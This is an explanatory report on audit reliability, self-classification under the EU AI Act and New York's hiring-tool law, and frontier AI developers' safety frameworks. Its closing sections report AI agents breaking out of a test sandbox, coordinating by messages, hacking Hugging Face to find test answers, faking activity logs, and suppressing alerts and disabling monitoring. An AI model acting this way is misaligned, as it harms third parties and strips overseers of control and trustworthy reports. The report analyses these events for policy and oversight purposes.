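Both systems inspected a factory called Multifabs, which allows a rare direct comparison. In April 2014 the Accord found 73 fire hazards, 22 electrical hazards and 7 structural ones. Kelly and colleagues report that 63 life-threatening problems remained a month before TÜV Rheinland audited the factory for BSCI. The BSCI summary called the factory well maintained, listed nine safety issues and asked for no follow-up. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which published this comparison, had signed the Accord as a witness and wanted the Accord to look good. But the Accord's reports are public, so anyone can check the Accord's findings.

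The Accord's inspectors also missed a danger, because they left boilers to the government. In July 2017, a boiler at Multifabs exploded and killed more than ten people. Kelly and colleagues say boilers were within the scope of the BSCI audit.

When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. Many factories were years behind schedule. The percentage counts a missing exit sign and a missing sprinkler system equally, and factories tend to leave the expensive repairs until last. It also covers only factories that supplied the signatories, which leaves out many small subcontractors.

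The Accord also had no randomly chosen comparison group. Bangladesh's government and a separate group of mostly American brands ran inspections after the disaster too, so some repairs would have happened anyway. Still, engineers verified the repairs, which is better evidence than most company-run programmes offer. The Accord did not change how brands negotiate. The prices they paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% between 2013 and 2018, according to research that Kelly and colleagues cite, which left factories with less money for safety and wages. In 2020 a local council that includes factory owners took over the inspections.

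### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who check a company's sustainability report offer two levels of confidence, called limited and reasonable assurance. Suppose a retailer reports that it inspected 500 suppliers and found 12 cases of withheld wages. For limited assurance, an accountant might interview the sustainability manager, compare the figures with last year's and ask about anything unusual. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also test how the retailer collects its data, trace a sample of the 500 inspections to the original records and perhaps visit some sites.

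With limited assurance, the accountant states that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. With reasonable assurance, the accountant gives a positive opinion that the report is right in all material respects, as in an ordinary financial audit. A reader could easily mistake a limited assurance statement for this positive opinion.

The EU's 2022 sustainability reporting directive started with limited assurance and planned for a possible move to reasonable assurance, which is stricter. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 2028 if it judged the move feasible. The amending directive of February 2026, which also cut back the due diligence rules, dropped that plan. The main argument for dropping it was cost. Many companies were still building the systems that produce the data, so an expensive audit might mostly confirm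 that the data was poor. But without the prospect of a stricter check, companies have less reason to improve those systems.

The larger problem, which reasonable assurance would not have solved, is that an accountant can verify that the retailer reported every case it found, but not that it found every case. The retailer also normally appoints and pays the accountant.

### Conditions for a useful audit

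The arrangements differ mainly in who controls the auditor and what happens after a bad result.

| | Typical factory audit | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory or buyer | Plant | Random draw | Committee of brands and unions |
| Who pays | Factory or buyer | Plant | Central fund | Brands |
| Who checks the auditor | Owner of the standard, if anyone | Regulator, rarely | Engineers who repeat readings | Unions and the public |
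| Who sees the results | Client | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Everyone |
| After a bad result | Buyer decides | Penalties, mostly for extreme violations | The same penalties | Factory must repair or lose its buyers |

The Accord suggests that an interested party can pay for an audit without making it unreliable, as long as someone with opposing interests helps appoint the inspectors. Brands wanted cheap clothes, but unions had an equal say. The inspected factory couldn't dismiss the inspectors under either the Accord or the reformed Gujarat system.

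An honest report also needs a regulator or buyer who will act on it. In Gujarat, the new rules reduced false passes more for air pollution than for water pollution, yet only water pollution, the regulator's priority, clearly fell. The regulator used its harshest penalties, threatening closure or cutting off utilities, in over 70% of cases above ten times the limit but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. The plants that cut their pollution were those most likely to face these penalties if their pollution was reported accurately.

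Some companies avoid the audit altogether. About 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no report in a given year, under either set of rules, and these plants appear to have included especially dirty ones. Regulators therefore need to enforce the audit requirement itself.

The hardest condition to meet is that a second person must be able to check the result. Two engineers can sample the same waste water ten days apart and expect similar readings, but sexual harassment leaves nothing to sample, and workers may not mention it while their manager is in the next room. The audit firm ELEVATE told Kelly and colleagues that 28% of workers it surveyed in India in 2018 had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while its auditors identified inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.8% of audits. The first figure counts workers and the second counts audits, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Auditors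 would probably find more harassment if they interviewed workers away from the factory.

Repeating the same kind of audit doesn't ensure that problems are found and fixed. In 2015, brands and their auditors inspected the Hansae garment complex in Vietnam 26 times. Labour rights investigators then found widespread wage theft, and temperatures above the legal limit of 32°C in six of the seven buildings they measured. The 26 reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed these problems or reported them and the brands did nothing.

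## What happens when a provider decides for itself whether a rule applies?

If a provider wrongly decides that a rule doesn't cover its product, it usually has little or nothing to file, so the mistake is hard to find. Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells hiring software can decide that its product is not a high-risk AI system and skip most of the Act's duties. The company must still write down its reasons and register the product, though the 2026 amendments weakened this safeguard. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires no such record. Researchers checked 391 employers for the bias audits the law requires and found audits for 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

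A company's decision that a rule does not apply to it can be harder to check than its decision about how to manage a risk. A company that manages a risk badly still has a vigilance plan or an audit report that a union, regulator or court can criticise, but one that decides it is outside the law may have no document at all. Suppose 200 products on a market are high-risk and their providers wrongly exempt 20 of them. An inspector who examines every product classified as high-risk will still miss all 20.

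### How Article 6 works

Article 6 of the AI Act contains the test for high-risk systems, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. Some systems qualify because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Others qualify because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including policing, education, credit and employment. A provider whose system might be on the list works through four steps.

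1. **The list.** The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The provider defines what its system is intended for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that having a human make the final decision doesn't take a system off the list.
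2. **The exemptions.** Under paragraph 3, a listed system is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents. It improves finished human work, for instance by polishing a text. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. Or it does preparatory work, such as indexing files.
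3. **Profiling.** A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of those conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work.
4. **The record.** Under paragraph 4, a provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database.

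The guidelines tell providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The written assessment should describe the system's purpose, explain why its use is on the list, name the exemption and say why the system doesn't profile anyone. If an authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules, but that intent is harder to prove than a mistake.

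The record depends on where in the test the provider stops.

| Provider's conclusion | What it must write or file | What the public can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| The use is not on the list | Nothing under Article 6 | Nothing |
| The use is on the list, but an exemption applies | A written assessment and a registration | A short database entry |
| The system is high-risk | Full technical documentation and a registration | A longer database entry |

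A provider that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off arguing that its product isn't on the list than claiming an exemption. It could describe its software as a general tool for organising documents and leave recruitment out of the stated purpose. An authority could still check how the provider advertises the software, but it would first have to notice the product.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

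The Commission had proposed ending registration for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, keeps registration and calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the regulation removes the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available from the form.

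A database entry will still name the condition the provider relies on. A rejected job applicant could learn from it that the provider considers the software's work a "preparatory task", but not why. National authorities can still request the full assessment. The change saves the provider very little work, since it has to write the assessment anyway.

The regulation also postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. The bodies published one that October and were still working on the rest.

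Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A company that sells hiring software to private employers in November 2027 will therefore also have to decide for itself, each time it updates the product, whether the design has changed significantly.

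### Two honest providers and one sorting tool

Suppose an employer receives 800 applications for an accounting job that requires an accounting qualification, fluent German and five years of relevant experience. A software tool reads the applications and sorts them into two folders, "meets requirements" and "requirement missing". It gives no scores, and recruiters can open both folders.

One provider might honestly consider this tool exempt because the employer chose the requirements and the software only compares them with what applicants wrote. The Commission's draft exempts software that arranges CVs in a searchable database, as well as a tool that checks applicants' professional accreditation against an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The provider would add that reading a qualification off a CV doesn't evaluate anyone's personality or predict their performance,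 so the tool doesn't profile people.

Another provider might consider how recruiters use the results. If the tool puts 120 applications in the first folder and the recruiters read only those, it has rejected the other 680 people without any human considering them. Annex III mentions filtering job applications, and the draft treats software as high-risk if it assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the selection criteria. The tool has to judge the applicant to decide whether three years of part-time bookkeeping count as relevant experience, and that may be profiling.

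Under the draft guidelines, the second provider has the better case, mostly because of the experience requirement. If the employer had asked only for the qualification, and the tool had checked it against a register, the case for the exemption would be much stronger. But the provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when the employer has not yet set its requirements.

Later changes can also affect whether the tool is exempt. Adding a button that shows the best matches first would turn it into a ranking system, which the guidelines treat as high-risk. The guidelines also treat connected systems as a whole, so a harmless sorting module loses its exemption if it forms part of a system that ranks candidates. The categories are not easy to apply, even for the people who wrote the guidance. Their draft describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory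 tasks.

### How often is the answer unclear?

The best-known figure comes from appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which could not clearly classify 40% of the AI systems it examined. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, applied the draft rules to 106 systems for ordinary company functions such as purchasing and marketing. It classified 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited, which left 42 unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

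The figure is now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI took its examples from a public library rather than a random sample of products, and it worked from drafts of the Act. Some of the questions it raised now have answers. For instance, it asked whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting "on behalf of" the police, and the Commission's draft says it is not. The 2026 amendments also clarify that software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

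Of ten human resources systems, appliedAI classified nine as high-risk and one as unclear. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Hiring software may have become harder to classify since then, because the exemptions in the final Act give providers several new arguments that their systems are not high-risk.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested how people in industry apply the final Act. They built a web tool that assigns a risk category based on answers to a series of questions, and had two legal experts check it. They watched 11 employees of a large company use it on real projects, then collected data from 67 more who used it alone. People struggled with the legal definitions and the scope of the rules, but clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. All three researchers have ties to Siemens. The participants worked for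 a company with more than 100,000 employees, which can afford to build such a tool, while a small firm might have to rely on whatever it finds online.

These studies measure uncertainty about classification, but not how often providers classify wrongly. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports a later classification of 628 German startups, but researchers at the appliedAI Institute made the decisions, not the startups. To measure the error rate, an authority would have to check a sample of providers' own classifications against the law.

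### New York City's missing audits

New York City has more experience with self-classification. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

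The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is outside the law, and only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them "unfettered". That is slightly overstated, since the city can challenge an employer's decision, though it has rarely done so.

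In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The compliance rate is

18 ÷ the number of employers the law covers.

The compliance rate is under 5% if the law covers all 391 employers, but 50% if it covers only 36. The students had no way to find out which rate was closer, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

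In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants normally learn about a hiring tool from the notice, and an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't post one.

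### Which companies do due diligence laws cover?

France has the same problem with its vigilance law. The government has published no official list of covered companies, so campaign groups compiled their own from the employee numbers they could find. A missing vigilance plan isn't always a breach, since some large groups employ too few people in France for the law to apply. If a group isn't publicly traded and doesn't publish its employee numbers by country, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law applies to it.

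Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to make two such decisions. A company that decides its products don't need any of the four minerals files nothing. One that uses them but finds no reason to believe they came from Congo or a neighbouring country only has to file a short public description of its inquiry. As under the AI Act, only the second decision leaves a record, and that record is brief.

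The US securities regulator had expected the rule to affect about 6,000 companies, but about 1,300 filed in the first year. The estimate may have been too high. Some companies may also have been unaware of the rule or decided too readily that it didn't apply to them. As with the New York employers, the number of filings doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

A government could at least collect headcounts. France could use payroll records to publish a reasonably accurate list of the companies its law covers, but an authority could not determine from any existing record whether a hiring tool "materially influences" a decision.

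### Why let providers decide?

The provider knows what its software does, and an official would have to learn this from the provider's documents. Self-classification is also fast. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring providers to notify an authority when they considered a listed system harmless, and giving the authority three months to object. Software companies often release several updates in that time.

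Cost is the strongest argument. Suppose providers claim 10,000 exemptions a year and an official needs two working days to review each one. At 220 working days a year, that would take

10,000 × 2 ÷ 220 ≈ 91 full-time officials,

more than twice the number BAFA had working on supply chains in the summer of 2026. Most would spend their time confirming that scheduling software is scheduling software.

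Providers also make mistakes in both directions. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk category when in doubt and warned that this would discourage investment in useful products. European officials had told appliedAI that most unclear cases would probably be low-risk. If both were right, self-classification might make companies too cautious, at least those that take the Act seriously.

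An authority could check a sample of the classifications rather than accept them all. Reviewing a random 5% of the 10,000 exemptions would take fewer than five people. If a tenth of the exemptions were wrong, the reviewers would find about 50 mistakes and could estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. The AI Act's register makes such a sample possible, and New York has no equivalent. The sample would still miss every product whose provider had decided it wasn't on the list.

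### When a developer decides that its model is below a threshold

Frontier developers make a similar decision about capability thresholds. If a developer concludes that its model can't give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the extra safeguards in its framework don't apply, so an auditor of those safeguards has nothing to check. Outsiders may still be able to detect a mistaken conclusion, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. But the developer writes both the threshold and the summary, whereas EU legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses.

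The EU gives providers less freedom to decide whether its rules for the most capable models apply to them, because the Commission decides on exceptions. Once a model is covered, the provider's own people judge its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A separate assurance team could correct a colleague's mistake, but the provider defines and assigns these roles.

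Even a careful developer can get the answer wrong, because tests are imprecise. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain type of dangerous task, and a new model's true rate is 52%. On a test of 100 such tasks, the standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The true rate is only 0.4 standard errors above the threshold, so the model has about a one-in-three chance of scoring below it. A developer that repeats the test after a disappointing result and reports the lower score makes this error more likely, even if it had a good reason for each repeat.

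The developer can reduce this risk by applying the safeguards at a lower score. If it acts at 40%, the chance of missing this model falls to about 1%. But a model with a true rate of 45%, which doesn't need the safeguards, would then get them about 84% of the time. Anthropic accepted the risk of unnecessary safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before establishing that the model required them. Under the American state laws, the developer chooses the margin, and it bears the burden of too much caution but only part of the harm from too little.

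More precise tests don't help if the framework's wording is unclear. For example, the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 was largely about whether the company's own framework required a safeguard for the model.

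## How well have frontier developers kept to their own frameworks, and who has enforced them?

Outsiders often can't tell whether developers have kept to their frameworks, because many of the commitments are too loosely worded. The most prominent public allegation of a breach, against OpenAI in February 2026, turned into an argument about what the company's framework meant. Companies dropped other commitments when they rewrote their documents. California's SB 53 has led to no known penalty so far. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company in July 2026, a state official said the incident was not serious enough for the law to require a report. The attorney general later sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

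### What do the frameworks promise?

The first promises were voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models and protecting the weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was just over half the available marks. Eleven companies scored zero for securing their weights because they had published no evidence of keeping that promise, though their security may still have been good.

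At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, many of them the same, agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. That leaves 40% of the signatories without one, about the same as the share of companies that did not comply at all with the UK Modern Slavery Act in 2019.

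In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

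Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They did this because, as they acknowledge, low marks against the nuclear industry's standards might only mean that AI is a young industry.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
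| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Analysing the risks of a new kind of model is harder, and even the best practice in that area scored poorly.

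All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" that nobody has defined in measurable terms. METR quotes OpenAI's biology threshold, "meaningful" help to a novice, and Anthropic's at the time, which was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. If novices using the model made 40% fewer serious mistakes in a trial, either company could argue that its model was above or below the threshold.

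Commitments to stop are similarly weak. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. But Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Companies did much the same in their modern slavery statements, where they covered the required subject but said little about it.

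These scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments and did not check whether companies kept them. The benchmark also comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. A company may do more than it writes down, especially if the law penalises it for breaking its written commitments.

In newer ratings, Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. KQED reported in the summer of 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, had warned that many of them were quietly walking back their safety commitments.

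### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

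The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about what triggers the requirement. The Midas Project thinks a high cybersecurity rating is enough, while OpenAI says the model must also have long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently over long periods. The disagreement affects GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI gave it a high cybersecurity rating but classified it as lacking long-range autonomy.

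That classification is uncertain. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project points out that an older and less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI left the safeguards out because its tests had not shown autonomy. Given this uncertainty, it could have kept them in place until it had a better test.

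The framework's general rule doesn't make clear whether a developer needs safeguards against the model itself. As METR quotes it, the rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before a model at the high level is released. That risk could be criminals using the model to hack, the model hacking on its own initiative, or both. Safeguards against the model itself are needed only if the risk includes the model hacking on its own initiative.

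OpenAI's defence is also slightly awkward. The company calls its own wording ambiguous and says it clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Even if the clause was ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it and could have clarified it before it had a model that the clause might cover.

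A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke its framework and whether the system card explained the framework or changed it. If the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish a justification. Courts usually interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. A similar rule for frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

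The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) still described the breach only as something "some have claimed".

### Rewriting the commitments

A company can avoid this kind of dispute by changing a commitment before having to act on it. Anthropic published the first framework of this type in 2023, and in December 2025 METR counted it among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

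Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that no single company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new version of its framework separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Critics answered that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped the promise as pausing was about to become expensive.

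Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a prediction about its competitors. A Google DeepMind employee made much the same point when asking whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily, in an interview described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But a commitment that depends on competitors is harder for outsiders to enforce, because they would first have to establish who is ahead. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together.

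California's SB 53 did not prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate framework for the law in December 2025, so its better-known policy was largely voluntary. Even if the law had covered that policy, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and give a reason.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but kept its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain, which has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, compared the two.

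| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a critical capability in biology, cyberattacks or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluators | They take part in evaluations and test the safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety advisory group | It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are good enough | No such role |
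| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The state can seek penalties if OpenAI breaks its compliance document, but not merely for breaking the Preparedness Framework. One would expect companies to separate the two under a law that penalises them for breaking promises they don't have to make. OpenAI may also have had a more ordinary motive, since lawyers like a compliance document to contain only what the law requires. The act still bars OpenAI from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which could include falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework.

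The last row of the table may describe a legal problem for OpenAI. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. OpenAI may have left out part of this description, if Not For Private Gain has read the new framework correctly.

OpenAI has acted on the older framework at least sometimes. When its next model, Astra, approached the critical level for cyberattacks, the company paused some training and testing. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and that nobody had resisted.

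But the framework contained no safeguards for a model at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it put Astra in that category. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The framework led OpenAI to slow down, but the company then had to improvise safeguards that the framework should have contained.

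### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used agents, AI systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

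Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and it had found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that customers use.

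Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on the company's disclosures, agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the cyberattack tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that it was not running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

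OpenAI misjudged its test environment and, more than once, the importance of a strange event. These errors did not depend on a mistaken capability threshold, since OpenAI was testing the models because it knew they were good at hacking. Developers normally make such judgments without any outsider knowing, but these became public because the agents had broken into another company, which noticed.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

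Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is plainly right for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, which require actual harm. The agents did not kill or injure anyone or cause close to $1 billion in damage.

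The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, comes closer to what happened. According to Mission Local, the nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test. The law exempts only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED sums up the difference by saying the models were told to hack but not to leave the building. The exemption may therefore not apply.

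The law also requires that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state could still argue that it did not. The act doesn't define "materially", and one could argue that hundreds of agents hiding their activity while they attacked a real company did show such a risk. The state's reading is defensible, but a court might disagree. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, while the attorney general enforces the duty to file them.

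Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly audits. Nobody can test his claim, but the first major loss of control to become public was a break-in that hurt nobody, and legislators drafting SB 53 plainly had a different kind of accident in mind, since they wrote most of the definition around deaths and injuries.

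Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Part of the reason is confidentiality. The public can't see OpenAI's summaries to the state of risks from internal use, so it can't tell whether OpenAI described the danger in them.

### Enforcement under older laws

States with no frontier AI law reacted first. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could show it could do so safely.

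A company that stopped such tests for long in response to that last request would know less about the danger of its own models, because it needs the tests to find out whether a model has crossed its cyberattack threshold. A better test environment would address the attorneys general's concern without this loss of knowledge, and the wording of their request allows for one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said his team was looking very closely at Anthropic as well (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own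 inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount.

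OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The choice of law may have been practical. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so the state can challenge misleading safety claims without proving that OpenAI broke its framework. The word "unlawful" also lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. Public nuisance law lets a court order a company to end a danger to the public. French courts make similar orders under the vigilance law but have refused to choose the measures themselves.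 A California judge may be just as reluctant to design a test environment for AI agents.

The most useful new fact in the complaint is a number. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, the state alleges, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the company disclosed at most

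27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

of the incidents it knew about. In supply chain reports, outsiders can almost never separate what a company found from what it disclosed. Here they can make an estimate, because a public authority investigated. OpenAI may dispute the count, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. SB 53 probably did not require it to report most of them.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The EU's reporting rules are broader than California's in that the Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model as reportable even if nobody is hurt, and it sets a deadline of days. Whether a break-in by agents during an internal test counts would depend on how the AI Office interprets the Code. Four months is too short to judge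 the office as an enforcer. It would normally begin a case by asking the company for documents, which it can do without telling the public.

### Proposals for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by extending it to models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support the second, SB 53, until Newsom had signed it.

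The Next Web reports that OpenAI wanted to limit the definition of such incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the behaviour OpenAI reported in early October, when it had found that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A model that does this may be just as dangerous as one that breaks into another company, and outsiders are much less likely to find out about it.

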